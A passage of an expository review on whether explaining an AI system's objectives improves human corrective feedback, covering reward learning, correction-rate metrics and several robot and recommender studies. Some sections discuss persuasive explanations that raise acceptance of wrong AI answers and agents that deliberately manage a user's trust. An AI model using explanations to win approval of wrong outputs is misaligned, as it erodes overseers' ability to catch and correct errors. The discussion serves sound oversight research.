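# Do explanations of a model's objectives improve human corrective feedback?

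## What corrective feedback is and how its quality is measured

Corrective feedback is any input a person gives an AI system to indicate that its output or behaviour was wrong and how to change it. For example, an annotator might relabel a misclassified photograph, a warehouse worker might push a robot arm away from the wrong shelf, or a programmer might reject an AI agent's plan. Developers train systems on this input because they can rarely write down in advance everything they want a system to do.

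The person correcting a system usually sees only what it did, not its objective or its reasons. The objective is what the system is trying to achieve, whether someone wrote that down or the system learned it from people. An explanation is anything beyond the output itself that conveys the objective, the plan or the reasons to that person. Explanations may not lead to better corrections, though it seems obvious that they should.

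The case in favour comes from reward learning, in which a system infers a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, from what people do. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Sanneman and Shah argue that people who can see the gaps in the inferred reward will teach the system more efficiently and effectively. Their premise is reasonable, because people who teach robots typically cannot see what the robot has already learned, whereas a human pupil's face reveals a good deal, as Huang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019). But Sanneman and Shah offer the benefit to teaching as a reason to study reward explanations, not as a result they measured.

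An explanation can also make feedback worse by persuading the reviewer. A reviewer who reads a fluent justification for a wrong answer may accept an answer they would otherwise have rejected. Accepting a system's output when it is wrong is called over-reliance, or rubber-stamping once approval becomes routine. Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) coined the term "influential inseparability" in *Coadaptive Value Alignment* for a closely related problem: an agent that can change a person's mental state for the better can use the same mechanism to change it for the worse. The paper considers agents that deliberately manage a user's trust, but an explanation can have both effects without being designed to.

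The disagreement matters most for scalable oversight, methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily judge unaided. A reviewer of such a task can't check the system's output against a known answer and may have to rely mostly on the system's own account.

### What people correct and what a system can show them

Feedback comes in many forms. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, survey them: people choose the better of two robot trajectories, demonstrate the task, push the arm, switch the robot off, give instructions in words, or hand out rewards and punishments. Their proposal is to treat every one of these as a choice from a set of options, where each option stands for some behaviour of the robot. Someone who hits the off switch had two options, and the other was to let the robot carry on. The probability that a person picks option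 c is then

P(c) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′))

where R(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for, the sum runs over all the options, and β describes how reliably the person picks the better one. The learner works backwards from the choice to the rewards that would make it likely.

What a system can show also varies. It can display the reward weights it has inferred, its uncertainty about them, the plan it is about to carry out, or its reasons for a single output. For classifiers, *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes explanations that justify one decision by pointing to input features, training examples or higher-level concepts from those that give rules summarising the whole model. Any of these can be faithful, meaning that it states what actually produced the behaviour, or merely plausible.

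*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), a follow-up by Sanneman and Shah, compared ways of conveying a reward function. Displaying the reward information directly worked well regardless of how many features the reward had, but full or nearly full information was associated with a heavier workload. Abstractions, which simplify the reward into a coarser form, supported understanding better than the other indirect techniques and were associated with a lighter workload in complex settings. The experiments assessed whether people understood the reward. They did not test whether those people would then correct the robot better, and the argument for explaining rewards depends on that.

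### How a correction changes a learned reward

Much of the robot research makes the reward a weighted sum. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use the example of an arm carrying a mug of coffee from a cabinet down to a table. Suppose that the person sitting nearby wants the mug to travel low and stay upright. The reward of a path ξ is

R(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ)

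where Φ₁ measures how close the mug stays to the table, Φ₂ measures how upright it stays, and θ holds the two weights. Only the person knows θ. The robot has an estimate, θ̂, and follows whichever path scores highest under that estimate.

A push on the arm doesn't specify a whole path, so the method has to fill one in. It bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping the two ends fixed, and takes the bent path ξ_h to be one the person prefers to the planned path ξ_r. Losey and colleagues assume that people push towards higher reward while staying close to what the robot was already doing. With a few approximations, that assumption yields a short update rule:

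new θ̂ = θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

Here α is a positive step size. If the person's path has more of some feature than the robot's path does, the weight on that feature goes up.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the robot starts with θ̂ = (0, 1), which gives height no weight and scores paths only on spilling. It plans a high path with features (0.3, 0.9). The person presses the arm down, which gives a path with features (0.8, 0.9). With α = 0.5, the new estimate is (0.25, 1). The high path now scores 0.975 and the low one 1.1, so the robot carries the mug low for the rest of the trip.

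But people are clumsy with robot arms. If the same push also tilts the mug, giving (0.8, 0.6), the update becomes (0.25, 0.85), and the robot wrongly learns that keeping the coffee upright matters less than it had assumed. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. To prevent it, they have the robot assume that each push is meant to correct a single feature, guess which one, and update only that feature's weight. In this example the push changes height more than tilt, so the weight on uprightness stays at 1.

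The rule requires only that the corrected path be better than the one it replaced. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, take the same view of 876 corrections from a pool of 120 people. They say a correction may be only an acceptable recovery from a bad position, well short of what the person would ideally have wanted. They also found useful information in the moments before the person stepped in, so the timing of a correction gives the learner information that the correction itself does not.

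### Four ways an explanation can change the feedback

An explanation can help the person spot an error, help them choose what to correct, help the learner interpret the correction, or lead the person to defer to the system. The first three effects would improve the feedback. All four can happen in the same session.

Spotting an error is the simplest form of corrective feedback. If the coffee robot displays its weights before it moves, a person can see the problem from the zero beside "height". With language models, the person usually needs something to check the explanation against. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who assessed claims with the help of an AI system compared its explanations with source documents, and often found the explanations useful as summaries when the two agreed. Nearly everyone who got no explanation also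 reported using the documents, so much of the help may have come from the documents themselves.

Sanneman and Shah suggest that explanations can improve feedback by helping people choose what to correct. People have limited patience, and a teacher who can see that the model has already learned uprightness well will use the next push to correct height. Teso and colleagues warn that uninformed feedback can waste the annotator's effort and eventually damage the model.

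Explanations can also affect how well a learner interprets feedback. Teso and colleagues describe EluciDebug, a program that sorts email into work and personal and shows users which words drive each decision. Suppose a colleague writes about baseball and the program files the message under work. If the user only relabels it as personal, the program has to infer which words caused the mistake. A user who can see the words and their weights can adjust the right one directly. Losey's robot faces the same ambiguity with the tilted mug and resolves it with an assumption. Explanations can make feedback harder to interpret, too. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it. An explanation changes what they expect, so the same thumbs-down may mean something different afterwards.

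Deference works in the other direction, and there is already a fair amount of evidence for it. Kim and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. When the answer was wrong and came with an explanation but no sources, participants got the question right only 17.2% of the time. In an exploratory analysis, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that the extra reliance produced by explanations came largely from trials where the prediction was wrong, and that overall accuracy hardly changed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder result, in which explanations raised adherence to correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% without a measurable drop in how often people overrode bad advice. But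 the effect on adherence did not differ significantly between good and bad advice, and the study warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell them apart.

### Counting good and bad corrections

Feedback quality has several aspects, which don't always improve together. The most direct measures count missed corrections, where the person lets a wrong output or action pass, and unnecessary corrections, where the person changes a right one. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the missed correction rate as the share of failures that the person did not correct, and the unnecessary correction rate as the share of successes that the person corrected.

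Suppose a system labels 100 items and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer changes 15 of the wrong labels and 4 of the 80 right ones. The missed rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%, and the unnecessary rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. If there are only two possible labels, changing a wrong label always corrects it. The reviewed labels then contain 9 errors, 5 that the reviewer missed and 4 that the reviewer introduced, so accuracy has risen from 80% to 91%.

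Label accuracy is the obvious summary figure, but it depends heavily on how good the system was to begin with. Here is the same reviewer, with the same two rates, next to one who approves everything:

| Reviewer | System accuracy | Missed rate | Unnecessary rate | Label accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects | 80% | 25% | 5% | 91% |
| Approves everything | 80% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
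| Corrects | 98% | 25% | 5% | 94.6% |
| Approves everything | 98% | 100% | 0% | 98% |

With the better system, the conscientious reviewer makes the labels less accurate, because they catch three quarters of a very small number of errors but wrongly change 5% of a very large number of correct answers. Anyone who judged reviewers by label accuracy alone would conclude that approving every answer was the better policy, even though it catches no errors.

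An experiment with AI explanations shows why both rates are necessary. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of which the AI had got wrong. An explanation arguing for the answer raised the share of answers people accepted from 57.3% to 66.0%, and the accuracy of their judgments from 53.8% to 58.3%. The whole gain in accuracy came from accepting more of the right answers. Working back from the published figures, people wrongly rejected about 25% of the right answers instead of 39%, but they also accepted more of the wrong ones, roughly 58% instead of 53%. People who saw arguments both for and against the answer accepted about 47% of the wrong answers and rejected about 32% of the right ones. Both figures are better than with no explanation,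 though the one-sided argument led to fewer wrongly rejected answers. With 25 people per condition judging four wrong answers each, a difference of five percentage points is about five judgments, so the experiment illustrates the need for both rates but doesn't settle how explanations affect them.

Both rates also depend on factors other than explanations. Wang and colleagues had 60 people supervise a robot arm through 64 pick-and-place trials each. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the others. Participants missed 11.3% of the worse robot's failures and 2.8% of the better one's. They made unnecessary corrections to 2.0% of the worse robot's successes and 9.8% of the better one's. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected trust to make people lax. They suggest that people hold a competent robot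 to a higher standard and are more lenient with a poor one. A study that compares explanations therefore has to keep the system's error rate the same across its groups.

Systems that learn a reward can also be judged by reward recovery, which is how close the learned reward comes to the person's own. When comparing the two, only the ratio between the weights matters, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change how paths are ranked. For example, (0.25, 1) and (0.5, 2) rank every path identically. Two rewards with different ratios can also produce the same behaviour in one room and different behaviour in another. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) ran a factor analysis of such measures and found two separate components, feature alignment (how similar the features and weights are) and policy alignment (how similar the resulting behaviour is).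 In most real settings nobody can observe a person's true reward directly, so experimenters either assign participants an objective or test the learned reward indirectly. Wang and Fitzgerald tested theirs indirectly, by checking whether it could identify the goal of the task and predict when a person would step in.

Developers ultimately want to know how well a model performs after retraining. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) retrained a classifier after every label a participant gave and tested it each time on a held-out quarter of the data. Performance after retraining is the most realistic of the measures but the least sensitive. A few better labels may not visibly change a model's performance, so a null result can hide a real difference in the corrections.

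### Why a study needs three arms

An explanation almost always accompanies an output, and seeing the output can change a person's judgment before they read the explanation. This pull towards an answer seen before judging is called anchoring, and Ghai and colleagues list it among the drawbacks of their own system with explanations. To separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, they compared three groups: one labelled items without seeing the model's prediction, one saw the prediction, and one saw the prediction with an explanation.

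A hypothetical example shows the problem with using fewer than three groups. Suppose that, on items the system labels incorrectly, people working unaided give the same wrong label 20% of the time, people who see the system's label agree with it 30% of the time, and people who see the label with reasons agree 35% of the time. Researchers who compared only the first and last groups would attribute the full 15-point increase to the explanation, which caused only 5 points of it. If they compared only the last two groups, they would measure the explanation's effect correctly but miss the 10-point increase from showing the label.

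This design is hard to apply to robots. People can't correct a movement they haven't seen, so the closest equivalent to a group without outputs is one that demonstrates the task from scratch. The middle group also gets some explanation. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that people work out what a robot has learned by watching how its behaviour changes after each correction, and that they get fewer such clues when the robot updates in batches. If one group's robot updates immediately and another's updates overnight, the experimenter has unintentionally varied how much explanation each group gets.

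### What a learner makes of silence

Supervisors usually leave a system's behavior uncorrected. In the robot experiments in *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), people intervened around 30–40% of the time. Many learning methods use the absence of a correction as feedback. Jeon and colleagues' formalism treats doing nothing as a choice like any other, and as evidence that the person prefers what the robot was about to do.

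A missed correction leaves an error in place and can also enter the training data as an approval. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes missed corrections more harmful than unnecessary ones, since a person who needlessly takes hold of the robot's arm still guides it to the right hole, and the robot still learns something true about the task. That argument holds for robot arms but not for an annotator who changes a right label to a wrong one, because that correction teaches the model something false.

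How much harm silence does depends on what the learner assumes about the person. If a good path has a reward of 1, a bad path −1 and switching the robot off 0, and β is 2, then by the formula above people let a good path run 88% of the time and a bad one 12% of the time. A learner that starts out 50% sure that a path is good will be 88% sure after one silence and 99.8% sure after three. But if the actual supervisor lets through 95% of good paths and half of the bad ones, three silences justify only about 87% confidence.

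Explanations could directly affect the second of those numbers. If they make reviewers more likely to agree with an output, the lack of a correction is weaker evidence that the output is right when it comes with an explanation. A learner that treats uncorrected outputs the same with or without an explanation would then become more confident than it should.

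## Robots that show a person which goals they have inferred

Sanneman and Shah argued that people would teach a robot better if they could see the gaps in what it had inferred. Testing this requires a robot that shows its inferences to the person correcting it. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, 2022) put simulated robots of this kind in a browser game and varied how much of the robots' reasoning people saw.

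### The Scout Exploration Game

A human commander works with three robot scouts that must cross an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles, from a base in one corner to a destination in the opposite corner. Only the scouts move, and each tile's contents stay hidden until a scout comes near. On the way, the scouts can try to save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore tiles or collect gold bricks. These goals conflict, since a detour for gold takes extra time.

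Each commander received one of seven missions, which gave the importance of four goals as percentages. The scouts couldn't see the mission, so they started with 25% for every goal and had to work out the real percentages from the commander's answers. In each round, every scout proposed a route and the commander accepted or rejected it. Scouts followed accepted routes as far as the terrain allowed. After a rejection, a scout made a new plan from the updated percentages and carried it out without asking again, so commanders couldn't steer the scouts by rejecting one route after another.

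The scouts always proposed the plan that scored best under their current weights. Yuan and colleagues decided against having them propose whatever would teach them the most, because the most informative proposals also tend to be the most uncertain, which makes robots look unreliable. Proposing the best plan also tells the commander a little about the scouts' objective, even without an explanation. If all three routes ignore the suspicious devices when devices are the mission's top priority, the commander can see that something is wrong.

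### What the scouts learn from a yes or a no

The learning rule has two steps. The first uses the literal meaning of an answer, which is that commanders tend to accept routes that serve the goals they care about. Let f(i) describe how the four goals turn out under plans that include scout i's route, and f(¬i) how they turn out under plans that leave it out. With θ̂ as the scouts' current weights, the probability that the commander accepts is

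pᵢ = exp(β·θ̂·f(i)) / (exp(β·θ̂·f(i)) + exp(β·θ̂·f(¬i)))

This is Jeon and colleagues' choice formula with two options. The scouts then shift their weights in the direction that would have made the actual answers more likely. After some rearranging, that direction is

g(m) = β Σ (mᵢ − pᵢ)(f(i) − f(¬i))

where mᵢ is 1 if the commander accepted route i and 0 if they rejected it. The weights move by η·g(m), with η as the step size. An answer the scouts expected barely changes the weights, and a surprising one changes them a lot.

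The second step uses what the commander could have answered and didn't. In Yuan and colleagues' example, someone who says they like warm coffee implies that they don't like it hot, because otherwise they would have said "hot". With three routes to accept or reject, the commander has eight possible responses. The scouts calculate where each of the eight would have moved their weights in the first step, and assume that a helpful commander tends to pick the one that brings them closest to the true weights θ:

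q(m) ∝ exp(−β₂·‖θ̂ + η·g(m) − θ‖²)

They then adjust their weights towards values that would make the actual response a better choice than the other seven. Since q depends on the true weights, which the scouts don't know, they use the result of the first step as a stand-in. The full update is

new θ̂ = θ̂ + η·g(m) + 2β₂η²·(g(m) − ḡ)

where ḡ is the average of g over all eight responses, weighted by q. Finally, the scouts adjust the weights so that none is negative and they add up to 1.

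In this example with invented numbers, a single scout starts with weights of 0.5 for time and 0.5 for exploration. It proposes a detour that changes the outcome by (−0.4, +0.4), losing time and gaining exploration. With equal weights these changes cancel out, so the scout estimates a 0.5 probability that the commander will accept. The commander rejects the route. With β = 1 and η = 0.5, the first update moves the weights to (0.6, 0.4), whereas an acceptance would have moved them to (0.4, 0.6). The second update, with β₂ = 1, accounts for the commander having passed up that alternative and moves the weights to about (0.70, 0.30).

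The rule comes from *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which proves that a learner can learn faster if it takes into account that its teacher chooses examples deliberately. The teacher needs to know roughly what the learner has learned so far, so in each round the learner reports its current predictions for the available examples. Explanations could similarly give the commander in the scout game some idea of the scouts' weights, which the commander needs to choose the most helpful response.

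The second step relies on commanders who choose their answers deliberately. If the scouts were already nearly certain that the commander would accept, they learn almost nothing from the acceptance in the first step. The second step can still move the weights, because it treats the acceptance as a decision not to reject. If the commander accepted out of habit, the scouts would be learning from a decision the commander never made. Yuan and colleagues used the same rule in every group, so the experiment doesn't show how much the second step contributed.

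### What the explanations changed

The participants were students at two Californian universities, with 45 in each of three groups after exclusions. The proposal-only group saw each route on the map with a sentence identifying it. The brief-explanation group also read what the route was good for, for instance that it ranked in the top 1% of sampled routes for saving time. The full-explanation group read all of this, plus the route's expected drawbacks and how the scouts' weights were changing. The explanations were faithful because the system filled sentence templates with the same estimates it used for planning.

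Yuan and colleagues measured reward recovery with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings. It is 1 when they agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other and about 0 when they are unrelated. Four goals make six pairs, so τ also indicates roughly how many pairs the scouts had ordered correctly, ignoring ties, compared with the three that guessing would get right on average.

| Group | τ between inferred and true weights | Pairs in the right order, out of 6 | Average rounds | Average playing time |
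|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | 0.2 | 3.6 | 15.4 | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanation | 0.4 | 4.2 | 16.4 | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanation | 0.5 | 4.5 | 16.2 | 32.3 minutes |

The groups already differed a quarter of the way through the game, and they still differed at the end (P < 0.001 at each of four checkpoints). The scouts learned about equally well from the two groups with explanations. So a single sentence per route roughly doubled the scouts' improvement over guessing, though they still ended well short of the true ranking.

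The participants also used sliders to estimate the scouts' current weights every two proposals. From the halfway point on, the full-explanation group was more accurate than the other two groups. The brief-explanation group did not outperform the proposal-only group until the end. The proposal-only group was no more accurate at the end of the game than at the start, which suggests that people learn very little about a robot's objective from watching its choices.

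The full-explanation group therefore knew more about the scouts' objective than the brief-explanation group did, yet its feedback was not measurably better. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have been too busy with the map and the messages to use the extra detail, or that choosing among eight responses takes only a limited understanding. The brief sentence may also have helped mostly by describing the route, with knowledge of the objective adding little. A commander whose mission puts time first knows to accept a route described as among the fastest, whatever the scouts' weights are. Without that description, the route's speed is hard to judge from a coloured line on a half-hidden map.

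Yuan and colleagues conclude that some explanations that help people interact with the robots may not improve their perception of how well the robots have inferred their values. The brief explanations are the clearest case, since they helped the scouts about as much as the full ones but left people with a less accurate picture of what the scouts had learned. Trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, even though the scouts had learned much less in one of them. The trust questions covered how confident people were in the scouts and whether they thought the scouts' actions would cause harm. The scouts always eventually reached the destination, which may have led people to trust them regardless of how much they had learned.

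The comparison between the proposal-only and brief-explanation groups comes closest to isolating the effect of the explanation. Both groups saw the routes and answered with the same buttons, the scouts planned and learned in the same way, and the games took about the same time. The brief- and full-explanation groups differed in several ways, including the costs, the weights and ten extra minutes of play. The scouts improved over the course of a game in all three groups, so that improvement is not evidence that explanations help. No group read equally long but uninformative sentences, so some of the effect could come from people paying more attention to each proposal.

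Another reason for caution is that Yuan and colleagues excluded 13 people because their alignment scores were outliers (4, 2 and 7 in the three groups, in the table's order). Excluding people based on the outcome being studied can distort the averages, though this seems unlikely to explain a gap this large. The researchers also measured the weights that the scouts inferred and didn't separate missed corrections from unnecessary ones, so it isn't clear whether the explanations led people to reject more bad routes or to accept more good ones.

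### Whether people can read a reward at all

The scouts had four weights, and realistic rewards may have many more. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, people understood the reward less well and reported a higher workload as the number of features grew. Sanneman's later experiments also varied how many tasks people did while the explanation was on screen and how many agents shared the work. Together, the results suggest a trade-off between complete information and workload. Scenarios with more agents got better subjective ratings, and Sanneman suggests that simple plans for many agents may be easier to interpret than complicated plans for a few.

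Abstractions are the obvious compromise, but Sanneman found that they have to suit the domain, the situation and the user. For example, a scout could summarise its four weights as "mostly speed, with little interest in side tasks", which a commander can take in at a glance. But if the scout has the right weight for gold and a far too low one for suspicious devices, the summary hides the error that the commander needs to correct. Sanneman and Tucker (2024) treated this problem more formally. They generated abstractions automatically and studied how workload relates to an explanation's complexity, and how understanding relates to its distortion, which reflects how badly someone can predict the original features from the abstraction. Minimising average distortion may be the wrong goal for corrections, because a small loss of detail matters a great deal if it concerns the feature that the robot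 has got wrong, and the designer usually doesn't know in advance which feature that is.

People also don't always learn much from explanations that look informative. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested explanations of an agent in a simple strategy game on 124 non-experts. One group saw saliency maps, which show what the agent is attending to, another saw bars showing the types of reward it expected, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

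A reward is harder still to read when a neural network computes it, because there is no short list of weights to display. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, proposed showing pairs of paths instead. If driving straight earns a car +4 and swerving earns it +2, a viewer can guess that the reward penalises swerving. They generated 1,000 such pairs in a simulated burning building, where the agent rescues people and fights the fire. A second neural network, used in place of a human viewer, got better at predicting the rewards of new paths after training on the pairs, though its predictions were still imperfect. The pairs therefore contain information about the reward, but this test did not show whether a person could extract it from a handful of them.

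### Correcting the explanation itself

In the scout game, the explanation accompanied a proposal, and people responded to the proposal. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) has the person judge the explanation directly. Its motivating example is a self-driving car that learns from drives in which people always stop for pedestrians walking dogs, and no dog ever appears alone. A reward for stopping for pedestrians with dogs fits these drives as well as a reward for stopping for pedestrians or dogs, but only the second makes the car stop for a stray dog. Collecting more drives of the same kind doesn't help distinguish the two rewards. In the paper's experiments, accuracy stopped improving after 128 example paths for rewards that were weighted sums and after 1,024 for neural networks.

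Their method starts with the most probable reward given the data. A tester picks a familiar situation, such as a pedestrian with two dogs, and asks the car to explain the reward there. The car responds with the reward and a score for how much each feature contributed to it. If "dogs" has a score near zero, the tester can see the problem without ever having thought of a stray dog. The tester rejects the explanation, the car offers a second one from another reward that also fits the data, and the tester picks whichever comes closer to the right reasoning. The method then recalculates the probability of each reward and repeats the tests:

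P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R)·P(D | R)·P(R)

where D is the driving data and C is the feedback on explanations. For weighted sums, P(C | R) is zero for any reward whose explanations contradict the feedback, so each answer eliminates candidates. If the pairs of explanations are random and the tester always ranks them correctly, each ranking halves the remaining possibilities on average. Seven rankings would then eliminate about 99% of them.

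The results depended heavily on what the explanation included. In the dog-walking task, the reward learned from data alone led to an average score of −4.19 in new situations. With explanations that gave the gradient (how much the reward rises or falls as each feature increases), the average rose to −2.01, almost the best possible score of −2.00. With saliency maps, the average was −15.6, worse than with no explanations. The saliency maps used only the gradient's absolute size, so they could show that dogs mattered but not whether encountering one was good or bad.

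Mahmud and colleagues used a simulated human in these experiments, averaged their results over 60 random seeds, and reported no human participants. Their analysis assumes that all the feedback is correct. When the tester approves an explanation, the algorithm records it as an exact statement of the right reasoning. For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights, so one mistaken approval leaves the wrong reward as the only candidate. One mistaken ranking permanently rules out the true reward. The experiments used 64 rankings for weighted sums, and someone who gets each ranking right 95% of the time has only about a 4% chance of getting all 64 right. The version for neural networks penalises contradictions instead of excluding them, which should make it more forgiving. But a method that learns from approved explanations is especially vulnerable to people approving them without checking,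 which the simulated tester never did.

### Readers who edited their own profiles

In *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (2007), Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues tested letting real people see and change what a system had inferred about them. The system, YourNews, recommended articles by comparing them with keywords from articles the person had already read. The experimental version displayed these keywords, with the most important in the largest type. Readers could remove a keyword with a click or add their own, and the recommendations changed immediately. The baseline version made recommendations the same way but hid the keywords.

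Ten graduate students collected news for reports on school security and on food contamination. Each used the visible profile for one topic and the hidden profile for the other, over two sessions. The visible profile made the recommendations worse, although Ahn and colleagues had expected it to improve them. In the second session, precision (the share of recommended articles that were relevant) stayed above 0.9 on average with the hidden profile. With the visible profile, precision among the top 20 articles averaged about 0.71. The share of relevant items in the reports was also lower with the visible profile, at 0.75 instead of 0.87. Those reports covered fewer of the important events, 60% instead of 75% on food contamination and 71% instead of 78% on school security.

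People who edited more tended to get worse recommendations. One participant removed 15 keywords, added one and ended with a precision of 0.30. The two who changed nothing had 0.94 and 1.00. Ahn and colleagues estimated that removing a keyword did about four times as much harm as adding one, but that estimate is very rough because each topic had only five people. The participant who removed 15 keywords also began the second session with the worst recommendations of anyone, so they may have been editing partly to repair a list that was already bad. Among the other four people on that topic, those who edited more still had lower precision.

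The experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing the profile from that of being able to edit it. The high scores of the two people who left their profiles alone suggest that editing caused the harm, but those two may have had no reason to edit because their recommendations were already good. In an earlier study cited by Ahn and colleagues, Waern found that editing could improve a poor profile and typically harmed a good one. Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky (2007), in *NewsMe*, tested another news system with an editable profile and also concluded that people should use this kind of editing with caution.

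Part of the problem was that readers were trying to express something the profile couldn't represent. Many were frustrated that articles repeating what they already knew kept appearing at the top, and Ahn and colleagues think some removed keywords to push those articles down. But removing a keyword affects every article that contains it. A reader who is tired of one story about contaminated spinach and removes "spinach" also loses the next report on the outbreak. The drop in the number of events covered suggests that such edits hurt readers by their own standards, and not only by the researchers' scores, which measured relevance but not novelty.

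The scouts' commanders didn't face this difficulty because they could see their true weights as percentages and only had to accept or reject a route. The learning rule then adjusted the scouts' weights. Readers of YourNews had to translate a vague wish into changes to the system's own representation. Making such changes can sometimes help. Ahn and colleagues cite a search experiment by Koenemann and Belkin in which people did 15% better when they could see and change the terms that the system had added to their query.

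Ahn and colleagues had hoped that immediate updates would let readers notice a bad edit and undo it. They think this didn't happen because readers couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones. In the YourNews questionnaires, participants' confidence in each version's ability to find useful information averaged 3.75 out of 5. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that research on learning from human feedback has paid less attention to whether users can judge if their feedback improved the system.

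## A robot that names the goal it is unsure about

Readers of YourNews had to find the faults in their profiles themselves, and their edits often made things worse. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a system that lets a robot arm work out where its own knowledge is weak and tell the person teaching it. People taught the arm by guiding it through a task, and it learned a better reward when they were told which feature it was unsure about. But much of the gain came from how the robot interpreted their demonstrations, and it's unclear how much the demonstrations themselves improved.

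### Neglected or unimportant

In their example, a person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the cup passes the laptop at a different distance each time. Later the robot keeps the cup upright but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop. It is unclear from the demonstrations whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to control the distance.

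Reward learning usually assumes the first. It uses a single β for how reliably the person picks better paths, which amounts to assuming that they attend equally well to everything. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

Here τ is a demonstrated path, φᵢ(τ) is the amount of feature i along it, θᵢ is how much the person values that feature, and βᵢ is how consistently they attended to it. βᵢ and θᵢ appear only as a product, so a low value of either has the same effect on the demonstrations.

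Suppose that two paths differ only in their distance from the laptop, with the far path scoring 1 on that feature and the near path 0. The probability that the person demonstrates the far path is exp(βθ) / (exp(βθ) + 1), which gives these figures:

| | Laptop matters (θ = 1) | Laptop doesn't matter (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Person attends to it (β = 5) | 99.3% | 50% |
| Person neglects it (β = 0.05) | 51.2% | 50% |

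If the person cares about the laptop and attends to it, about five demonstrations are typically enough to make "it matters" 20 times as likely as "it doesn't". If they care but pay it little attention, the same confidence takes nearly 10,000 demonstrations, and at β = 0 no number is enough. The robot doesn't know β either. If it assumes β is 5 and sees five far paths and five near ones, it will confidently conclude that the laptop doesn't matter, because someone who cared and paid attention would almost never take the near path.

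The same ambiguity comes up in driving, where someone who drives over ice may have accepted the risk or may not have noticed the ice. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers with limited attention and found that standard reward inference may fail to capture their behaviour. The paper's method estimates what a driver tends to overlook but assumes the driver's reward is known, whereas the coffee robot has to infer both.

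### Finding the neglected feature

Merker and colleagues' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. People who control a feature tend to produce similar values every time, so wide variation suggests the demonstrator wasn't attending to it. What counts as wide depends on the feature, so the researchers simulated demonstrators for each possible combination of attended features and recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrator attended to it and when they didn't.

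The method then compares every set of features that the person might have neglected:

P(H | σ²) ∝ P(H) · Π P(σᵢ² | oᵢ)

H is one such set, σᵢ² is the variance of feature i, and oᵢ records whether that feature is attended to or neglected under H. With four features there are 16 sets. Suppose that the observed spread in laptop distance is eight times as likely if the person neglected that feature, and that the spread of each of the other three features is four times as likely if the person attended to it. If all 16 sets start out equally probable, "only the laptop" ends up with a probability of 46%, "the laptop and the cup's angle" with 11%, and "nothing" with 6%. The robot would name only the laptop. It would be 89% sure that the person neglected the laptop but only 46% sure that they neglected the laptop and nothing else, and its explanation would include neither figure.

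Features that nobody cares about, such as the distance to an apple, also vary widely. To keep the robot from asking about them, the researchers had a language model judge whether a typical person would expect a clearly bad outcome if the robot ignored each feature. This screens out features that most people don't care about, but the robot would still ask about coffee passing over a laptop, even if its user is unusual in not minding that.

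The robot inserts the chosen feature into a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that take that feature into account. The learner then fits a single set of values θ to all the demonstrations. For the old demonstrations, it uses a low β for the laptop feature and a high β for the others, and for the new demonstrations it does the reverse.

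Suppose someone who hears about the laptop keeps well away from it but lets the cup tilt. A learner with the same β for every feature and every demonstration would take the tilt as evidence that keeping the cup upright matters less. A learner with separate β's would learn about the laptop from the new demonstrations and about the cup's angle mostly from the old ones. Losey and colleagues' robot limited such errors by updating only one feature per push, but it had to guess which feature the person meant to correct.

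In simulation, the method learned the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than versions that asked about random features. The simulated people always did what the robot asked and ignored every other feature, so those results don't show how real people would respond to the sentence.

### Twelve people and a real arm

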